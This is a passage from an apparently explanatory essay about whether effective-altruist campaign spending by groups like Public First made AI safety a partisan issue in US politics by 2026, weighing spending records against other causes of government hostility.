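In 2022 Asya Bergal worried that a policy project could make AI safety partisan, and Moss thought election campaigns were the most likely cause. By November 2026 this had partly happened. Republican officials were attacking effective altruism by name, while Democrats ran against the AI industry and won. The Guardrails Alliance's director had urged Democrats to distinguish themselves from Republican leaders on AI.

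But Public First's spending doesn't look like the cause. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson led its committee for Democrats, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart led the one for Republicans, according to Citation Needed. Its first advertisements praised two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts. In Florida, it spent nearly $857,000 supporting Republican Scott Singer and $740,000 opposing one of his primary rivals, according to UA.News. The $15 million it spent on Bores helped one Democrat against other Democrats. Some Democrats warned that the Guardrails Alliance could help Republicans by opposing members of their own party.

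The government had other reasons for its hostility, including a fear that regulation would help China and hurt the stock market. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the military, which had a separate dispute with Anthropic and had labelled the company a security risk. The attacks in September followed public warnings by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, not a new round of campaign advertisements. Anger about data centres would have given Democrats a popular issue even if no effective altruist had donated.

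Some partisanship would therefore probably have arisen without the money. The money may have made it worse by giving opponents names and sums to complain about, and the Wall Street Journal suggested in July that Anthropic's second gift could revive its feud with the White House. Nobody can measure this effect yet. One test would be to compare votes on the next federal AI bill between Republicans whom Public First supported and similar Republicans it did not, although the network chose people who already favoured safeguards, which could bias the comparison.
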